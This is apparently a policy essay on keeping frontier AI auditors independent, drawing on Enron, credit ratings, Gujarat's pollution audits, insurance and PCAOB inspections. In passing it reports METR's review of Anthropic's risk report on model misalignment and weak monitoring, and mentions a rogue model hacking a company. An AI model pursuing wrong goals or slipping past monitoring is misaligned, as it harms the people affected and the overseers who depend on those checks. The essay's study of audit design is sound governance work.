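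On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space, and kept no veto over publication, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is a surprising choice because the consulting company formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial reason to want Claude to do well.

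An early test of the redaction terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

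This is better than silent censorship, and Anthropic's reason is plausible. But readers of such a report cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions and have to trust METR, which makes its independence more important.

Amodei (2026) has since proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. A legal requirement would answer part of Gyges's criticism if it stopped companies from removing evaluators whose findings they disliked.

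### Evidence from Enron and credit ratings

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including advice. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen.

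The prospect of repeat work mattered too. In February 2001, Andersen's partners had concerns about Enron's accounting and discussed whether to keep it as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from advising on the client.

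A 15% limit would not have helped, because Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. The fees mattered much more to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. If large accounting firms start auditing frontier AI companies, a similar limit should apply to each office or partner as well as to the whole firm.

Enron was an extreme case, and broader studies of auditors have found mixed results. *Does size matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that local offices of the five largest audit firms were, if anything, stricter with their biggest clients, apparently to protect their reputations. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who sold other services were no less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. But *The Relation between Auditors' Fees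 for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services.

Fear of lawsuits and lost clients may well keep most accountants honest, at least when a mistake is likely to come to light. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, everyone can see reason to suspect the audit. But an AI auditor who wrongly accepts a weak safety argument may never be found out, because the model may not cause a disaster that year.

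Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer clearer evidence that payment matters. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while investors were still paying it. After it switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that would earn it higher fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to rate generously was greatest.

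Rating agencies also seem to have been more generous to the companies that brought them the most business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that top-rated mortgage securities sold by large issuers between 2004 and 2006 later lost more value than similar ones from small issuers. Investors had partly allowed for the more generous ratings by demanding higher returns from large issuers.

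*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving, but not those of other companies they covered.

Frontier AI auditing probably resembles the rating of mortgage securities more than ordinary accounting. It has only a few large clients, the products are new and complicated, and auditors have no long record of failures to check their judgements against. More competition among auditors might not help. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from the two established agencies became higher and less informative as a third, Fitch, gained market share.

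### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into the pattern of access and repeat work softening an auditor's findings. METR depends on Anthropic for access and published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, but the reviews did not become much milder.

Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal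 a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review under worse terms than METR has now. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made minor changes to the wording and method but didn't change any of their conclusions.

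METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

These reviews show that an evaluator with close ties to a company can criticise it in public, but they are weaker evidence about auditors in general. METR takes no fees and refuses donations from the company's staff, so it lacks the ties that were strongest at Andersen and the rating agencies. Anthropic also had less reason to use its veto when METR agreed with its main conclusion. A harder test would be a review that rejected a conclusion Anthropic needed to release a model.

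## Other ways to choose and pay auditors

METR can refuse fees because donors support it, but most auditors need a paying client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their auditors. It reports a test of such a system for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

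### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors, and prices fell so low that some auditors were presumably inventing their results. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), whereas three proper visits to a textile plant, with laboratory tests, cost about 40,000. This happened even though the state recertified audit teams every two years, could ban dishonest auditors, and didn't let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

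Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported, from a central pool of money raised for the study.
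- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest firms.

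Plants in the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked closure or the loss of their electricity if the regulator learned how much they polluted. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

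Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses separately. The parts probably also depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can take a bribe if nobody repeats the tests, and auditors known for leniency still win business if plants choose their own auditors. A government that copied only the central payment might gain very little.

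In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed price.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The trial had hundreds of similar plants and 30 to 40 audit firms that could all do the same work. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and its auditors have very different skills, so a random draw could send a specialist in biological weapons to inspect a company's computer security. Duflo and colleagues think assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn about the client, as it would at an AI company.

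A bigger difference is that pollution is easier to measure. A pollutant has a concentration and a legal limit, so a second reading can show that the auditor was wrong, but two honest AI auditors could test the same model and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant, and few AI regulators have comparable powers.

The back-checks probably carry over best. A second team could repeat a fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model with the same settings, which would expose careless or invented results. Repeating tests would be much less useful for checking the auditor's judgement.

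### Who would choose and who would pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to client payment but recommends none yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The alternatives differ mainly in whom the auditor must satisfy to get more work.

| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Whom the auditor must please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator-run fund | An administrator under public oversight | Developers, through compulsory fees | The administrator |
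| Industry levy | A non-profit that the industry sets up | Developers, by agreement | The non-profit and, indirectly, its funders |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer |
| Business customers | One customer or a group | The customers | The customers |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator picks its own projects, if the developer grants access | Donors | Donors and the developer |
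| Mixture | Ideally a body separate from every funder | Several of the above | The body that chooses |

### A regulator-run fund

The most detailed plan is in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Under this plan, a law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund. One body would decide which auditors are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the auditor for each job.

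Auditors would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an auditor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Auditors would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of the work. They would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults would reward exaggeration.

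Parts of this exist in other industries. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their medicines, without choosing the reviewers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The bank always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer itself. An AI regulator could copy the British system without setting up a fund, and use it only for companies whose ordinary audits looked doubtful.

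The main weakness is the administrator's discretion, which Gujarat's software removed. An auditor who wants the next contract has to please the administrator, who may have to please politicians. A government might want harsh findings about an AI company it is in a dispute with, or mild ones if it wants its companies to beat foreign rivals. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that approves auditors from political shifts. Some of them belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could win work from such a fund.

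### What an industry levy would buy

Companies could start a fund without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the first members together, and an independent non-profit would then run the fund and choose the auditors.

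Suppose six developers each spend $50 billion a year on data centres, chips and other capital for AI. At 0.05%, each would pay $25 million and the fund would receive $150 million. At the earlier estimate of $6.4 million per thorough audit, auditing all six would cost $38.4 million. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work would add about $7.7 million. The fund would have almost $104 million left.

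It couldn't spend the rest on more audits, at least at first. At $460,000 per person-year, $150 million would pay for about 326 person-years of specialist work, more than three times the annual supply of 96 calculated earlier. A levy of about 0.015% would cover the audits and repeat checks. Anything above that would be best spent on training auditors and developing better tests.

A fair levy would count data-centre rent as well as capital spending, because a developer that rents its data centres has little capital spending and would otherwise pay very little.

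A voluntary fund lasts only as long as its members want it to. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta for further money. An industry fund could even make auditors more timid, because falling out of favour with a fund that covered every developer would cut an auditor off from the whole market, whereas an auditor who upsets one client today can look for another.

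### Payment by insurers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) argues that insurers should assess AI developers. An insurer that covers a developer's liability has to pay when the developer causes harm, so it wants to know how risky the developer is. It could hire the specialists who now work as auditors and demand a new assessment before a large training run. Weil would make this insurance compulsory.

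Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, an American product tester that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest advice about electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people a toaster might burn are usually the ones who bought it. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who aren't its customers, such as a company that a rogue model hacks, so customers have less reason to insist on strict tests.

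#### Whether insurers can price AI risks

Insurers can probably price the smaller risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors. Weil notes that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which would also reward developers for making their systems easier to examine. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) more cautiously describes the methods for measuring AI risk as still maturing. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

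Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The average cost to society is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million. The insurer has little reason to spend more than that each year on preventing the disaster, even if spending $10 million would be well worth it to society.

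Weil accepts this limit. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants governments to keep watching the extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. He rightly adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. But an insurer would still decide how much containment to require based on its own losses.

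#### What insurers exclude and require

According to Wahl, most insurance policies are "silent" on AI, meaning they don't mention it, so insurers and clients may find out only after an accident whether the policy applies. Insurers are gradually adding wording that includes or excludes AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments settle insurers' requests about exclusions quickly, and insist on explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

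The easiest way for this model to fail is for insurers to exclude risks they find hard to assess, since that costs less than hiring auditors. Insurers competing for a few very large clients may also ask those clients fewer difficult questions.

Few insurers seem to require audits so far. The clearest exception is AIUC, whose insurance for AI agents depends on its own AIUC-1 certificate. In the report that Wahl discusses, Partnership on AI urges insurers to consider independent audits when they set premiums or conditions, which suggests that this isn't yet normal practice. Insurance looks more promising for ordinary AI products, where insurers see enough claims to learn from them, than for the worst risks from frontier AI.

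### Customers, donors and mixtures

Business customers have a direct interest in knowing the truth about what they buy. Ten hospitals could split a $500,000 audit for $50,000 each and ask about risks to patients, which a developer's own auditor might ignore. However, an eleventh hospital would gain by waiting for the others to pay. Kalkar and colleagues also note that customers rarely have enough information from the developer to support a proper audit. And a hospital has little reason to pay for a check on whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

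Donors can pay for work that no customer wants, but their money may come from the industry. Transluce got 32% of its 2025 revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR refuses such donations. Even donors who don't work for an AI company may depend on the industry's success. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings.

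*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluators belong to a network, made up of effective altruist charities and former AI company staff, that is too close to the industry. Its examples include a former OpenAI policy adviser who now runs an evaluation group, though such links don't prove that anyone softened a report.

Mixed funding reduces dependence on any one source. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US government and the motor industry, and separate committees oversee its research and review the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organisation that would both accredit and fund AI evaluators. This would be simpler to run, but an evaluator in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation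 and its income. Mixed funding can also fail if every funder expects another to fill a gap.

A compulsory levy with an independent administrator looks like the strongest of these options for frontier developers, because it stops the company from choosing its auditor without relying on the company's continued goodwill. Donors could still pay for new methods and for investigations that the administrator didn't want.

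### Rules for auditors whose clients still pay

Most AI auditors will probably keep working for paying clients for some time. Several rules can make this less risky.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is the easiest option to adopt. California and Illinois have one, and more than 100 people have called for the same by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The ban stops a company from paying extra for a clean report, but auditors can still be influenced by the hope of being hired again.

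Stricter rules would also limit auditors' consulting and other business with the companies they audit. The letter says that evaluators working inside a company should have no other significant commercial business with it. It came out on 18 September, the day Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture would have trouble meeting this condition because it is already Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

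Disclosure lets readers judge an evaluator's ties without disqualifying anyone, but the rules have to cover the relevant ties. The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also notes that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A cooling-off period would address recent jobs and could discourage some job offers.

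#### Rotation

Rotation forces a company to change its auditor, or the person in charge of the audit, after a set period. Its supporters hope a newcomer will be less friendly with the client and will notice what the last auditor missed.

Studies of financial auditing have produced mixed results. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China, where the partner in charge of an audit must step down after a fixed term. They found that auditors required more corrections to the accounts in the old partner's last year and the new partner's first. Partners may well take more care when they know a successor will soon read their files.

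Italy goes further and makes companies change the whole audit firm after nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new firms spent extra hours on the work, yet the quality of the accounts was lower in their first three years than later. A new auditor who also depends on the client can be just as lenient as the old one. In Gujarat, auditors filed false readings despite a three-year limit.

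For frontier AI, rotating the lead auditor makes more sense than rotating the firm. The firm would keep its knowledge of the developer's systems, and there may not be another qualified firm to replace it.

#### Personal signatures

A lead auditor who signs a report can't easily shift blame to the firm or to a subcontractor who did most of the work. In 2009, Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a financial audit to sign the audit report. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that signs of manipulated earnings then became less common and critical audit opinions more common, but audit fees also rose.

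The United States later began to publish the names of these partners without requiring a personal signature. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found no reliable improvement in audit quality. Signatures are still worth trying in AI because they cost little. But in a small field, an auditor who signs a harsh report may worry about finding another job, so signatures would work best alongside protection from retaliation.

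### How strict rules shrink the pool

Most of these rules shrink the pool of eligible auditors. Limits on consulting exclude many large firms, and cooling-off periods exclude people who have just left a frontier developer and know its methods best.

The number of auditors a rule excludes depends heavily on its wording. Suppose there are 300 frontier specialists and each of six developers recently employed a different 10% of them. If a rule bars people only from auditing their own former employer, every developer still has 270 specialists to choose from. If it bars them from all frontier audits, only 120 remain. With 40% of their time free, those 120 could supply 48 person-years, short of the 84 that six thorough audits would take on the earlier assumptions. The narrower rule protects less against bias, since someone who has just left one developer may be biased against its rivals, but it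 excludes far fewer people.

As another compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do a specific technical job on a larger audit but not lead it. The auditor should explain the exception and disclose it prominently. This seems reasonable for a few years, provided the lead auditor understands their work well enough to challenge it.

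Changing who pays auditors avoids much of this trade-off. Paying them from a pooled fund doesn't by itself disqualify any of them, and a steady income would make it easier for audit firms to hire.

### Progress by the end of 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* called in January 2026 for progress towards alternatives to client payment by the end of the year. Weil, the Federation of American Scientists, and Kalkar and colleagues published proposals between July and November, but Kalkar and colleagues found that frontier companies still choose and pay for their own evaluations.

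The largest new commitment follows the old model, in which the developer pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but is funding the work directly because neither exists yet. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than the whole six-company levy in the example above would raise, so a lack of money is evidently not what has held back a pooled fund.

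New legislation may make client payment harder to replace. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation that the Department of Commerce licenses. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five verification organisations. Weil says developers would typically choose and pay their assessors under both. Congress could still amend the FRONTIER Act before passing it, and a pilot like Connecticut's would be a good place to assign some auditors at random and compare their reports with those of auditors chosen by developers.

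## A body to inspect and discipline auditors

Changing who pays an auditor removes one reason for a lenient audit, but someone still has to check the quality of the finished work. Most schemes for AI auditors focus on vetting an applicant's staff, procedures and business ties before approval. After that, they mostly wait for complaints, as California will before it suspends an auditor.

Approval in advance keeps out obvious amateurs, but a well-qualified firm can still do a bad job. It might be short of staff and run only 40 of the 200 tests it planned, or tone down a finding after the client complains. Its application, written two years earlier, wouldn't reveal either problem, but an inspector who opens the audit file afterwards can count the tests and compare the drafts. Inspection can't prevent an incompetent firm's first bad audit, though, so a good system needs both advance approval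 and inspection.

### How the PCAOB inspects financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation with legal powers, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom showed that the accounting profession's self-regulation had failed, as the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* recounts.

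A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The board then inspects the firm every year if it has at least 100 listed clients, as six firms do, and at least once every three years if it has fewer. Inspectors review a selection of the firm's audits, choosing most because they seem risky and some at random.

For each audit, the inspectors read the auditor's working papers and question the staff. Suppose a client said its warehouse held goods worth $80 million. The papers should show that the auditor counted a sample of the goods and checked recent selling prices. If they show only that the warehouse manager confirmed the figure, the audit is deficient, even if the figure was correct.

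The firm sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to challenge it. It can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to review the findings before they become public. The PCAOB publishes more than 150 reports a year, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret for 12 months. The criticisms stay secret if the firm fixes the problems in that time. On 1 September 2026, the board released previously secret parts of two old reports because the problems remained (PCAOB, 2026).

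The board can fine firms and individuals, ban people from auditing listed companies and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because hundreds of staff had cheated in internal training exams, and permanently banned the firm's former head of assurance. Similar cheating could make AI auditors' exam certificates unreliable.

Cancelling a very large firm's registration is a less believable threat. The "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value, and if one of the four lost its registration, its clients would struggle to find another auditor. An AI overseer would have the same problem if only three or four firms could do a frontier audit.

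Listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through compulsory fees. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board members. The budget for 2027 is $350 million, as Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

### What the deficiency rates measure

The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB published the latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. The rates below come from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

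| Firm | Deficient audits among those inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The samples are small. Deloitte's 5% is three audits out of 64, according to the PCAOB (2026), and PwC's 9% is six out of 64. Results are much worse for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

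These figures don't measure the share of company accounts that are wrong, since an auditor can reach the right answer on thin evidence. They also don't show how many of a firm's audits are deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* cautions that results may not represent a firm's work as a whole or allow comparison between firms or years. The Center represents the audit industry, which has an interest in playing down these figures, but the caution is mathematically sound.

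A firm might have 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky. If 30% of the risky audits and 5% of the ordinary ones are deficient, its true deficiency rate is 7.5%. Inspectors who pick 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones should find a rate of about 25%. If they pick 20 risky and 44 ordinary ones the next year, the rate drops to about 13%, although the firm has changed nothing. An AI overseer that published a rate without explaining how it chose the audits would mislead its readers.

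### Doubts about the latest results

The Big Four's combined rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of the 2025 fall in the combined rate happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but offered no explanation for this one.

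The essay suggests that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings after firms complained. Part of its evidence is that the four reports were dated over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The essay calls this speculation because the law keeps the process secret. Inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they evidently haven't stopped looking for problems, though they could still be treating the largest firms more gently. A change in which audits they picked could also explain some of the fall in findings.

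The suspicion is stronger because the PCAOB has been under political attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The new board plans to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also wants to drop a 2024 rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

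Critics of the PCAOB also have a serious argument. Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator* describes a proposal by Christina Ho to absorb the board into the SEC within three years. Congress would then control the board's spending directly, and the board would have to follow the procedural rules that bind government agencies. A private body that can end someone's career should arguably meet those standards. The SEC already controls the board's membership and budget, so the PCAOB has less independence to lose than its legal form suggests.

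### The proposal for an AI equivalent

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, recommended a non-profit "auditor of auditors" in January 2026, before most of these changes. The body would set minimum standards for frontier AI auditors and check whether auditors follow them. It could grant and revoke accreditation, and fine auditors for serious violations or refer them to the authorities. It might also run a public website listing each developer's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

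A government would give final approval to the body's standards, which would give them public authority. As a non-profit, the body could pay more than government salaries, which it would need to do to hire people who could otherwise work for METR or OpenAI. According to the proposal, the United States already uses similar public-private hybrids to oversee stockbrokers and the electricity grid.

The proposed body would have several defences against capture, meaning control by those with a stake in its decisions. Its money would come from diverse sources, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members. The board would also include a significant number of people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB has a similar rule, which limits certified public accountants to two of its five board seats.

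If several governments had shared control of the PCAOB, the SEC couldn't have replaced nearly the whole board. But fines depend on national law, so each country would have to grant the AI body powers separately, and governments that disagree about AI could leave seats empty for months. The proposal would let standards vary between countries. That would make agreement easier, but developers might then prefer to be audited under the weakest version.

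The proposal gives little detail about routine inspections, but Kalkar and colleagues provide some. Their oversight body would examine a random selection of finished audits, as well as those with the most at stake and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failings would get no new work until the body had reviewed its status. These graded penalties would be easier to use than a ban when there are few auditors.

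### Re-performing an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an inspection method in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats the audit, which goes well beyond reading files. Suppose the first auditor reported that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack in 2 of 200 attempts, and concluded that the safeguards were adequate. A second team could check this in four steps.

1. It reads the file. If the file contains answers to only 120 attempts, the auditor has lost the rest or never made them.
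2. It marks the 200 saved answers again without seeing the original marks. If it counts 15 harmful answers instead of 2, the first auditor's marking was careless or lenient.
3. It repeats the same 200 attempts on the same version of the model and marks the answers in the same way. Five harmful answers could easily be chance, but 20 could not.
4. It spends as long as the first auditor did devising attacks of its own. If 60 out of 200 work, the original tests were probably too easy.

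The fourth step matters most for safety but gives the weakest evidence against the auditor, because the second team may be better at hacking or may know a technique that nobody had published before the first audit. The overseer has to decide what a competent auditor would have tried at the time. It would help to know how often good auditors disagree when they have the same evidence, and under the proposal, funders would start measuring this.

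Differences in access would spoil the comparison. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that the access an evaluator gets can shape its whole method. If the first auditor worked with the model's safety filters switched off, the second team needs them off too. The developer would have to keep the exact model and its filters, tools and instructions for perhaps a year after the audit. Interviews are harder to repeat because staff may have left or rehearsed their answers. The second team would therefore depend on the first team's interview notes.

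This is a problem for the Illinois law, which lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. An overseer with a nearly empty file couldn't tell whether the auditor had been careful. Germer (2026) makes a related criticism of the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

The PCAOB can learn most of what it needs from the auditor's papers. In frontier AI, much of the evidence stays on the developer's computers, and an auditor can't give a second team access to the developer's model. A law would therefore have to require both developers and auditors to cooperate with the overseer.

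Another difference is that a frontier auditor may do only three audits a year. If a fifth of its work were bad, inspecting one audit would miss the problem four times out of five. The overseer should probably read the file of every frontier audit and re-perform part of each. On the earlier assumptions, thorough audits of six developers would use 84 of the 96 person-years that specialists can supply. Repeating a fifth of that work would bring the total to about 101, slightly more than the supply, while repeating a tenth would bring it to about 92.

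### What auditors' own associations can do

Auditors could try to police themselves instead. The main attempt among those who evaluate frontier AI is the AI Evaluator Forum. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's invitation to the December 2025 launch, describes the group as a network of independent evaluators working in the public interest. The speakers came from organisations including Transluce, METR, AVERI, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

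The Forum released its standard, AEF-1, at the launch. It bars payment that depends on an evaluation's results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators should also be free to choose their own methods. Reports should identify the evaluator and state the scope of the work and any limits on access and publication. Kalkar and colleagues say that people who own shares directly in a company, or whose close family do, should stay out of its evaluation.

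These rules help readers notice a weak evaluation, but they don't require the tests to be good. An evaluator could disclose everything and still use 200 easy questions.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) covers ordinary AI systems, such as hiring software, more than frontier models. Experts in technology ethics founded it in late 2023. One of its leading members was Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose firm Eticas audits hiring tools. IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry* reported that the IAAA planned to offer resources and training, and eventually certification standards. In May 2026 it was still developing its code of conduct and a way to recognise training courses, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026).

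Neither association has the legal power to fine an auditor or stop it from working. Presumably, the most either could do is publicly expel a member that broke its rules. That could hurt a small firm whose clients care about membership, but a well-known evaluator could continue as before if a developer were willing to work with it. ISACA, an older professional body for technology auditors, shows that more is possible. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics*, anyone can report a member or certificate holder, anonymously if they wish. ISACA can then investigate and discipline the person, who can appeal.

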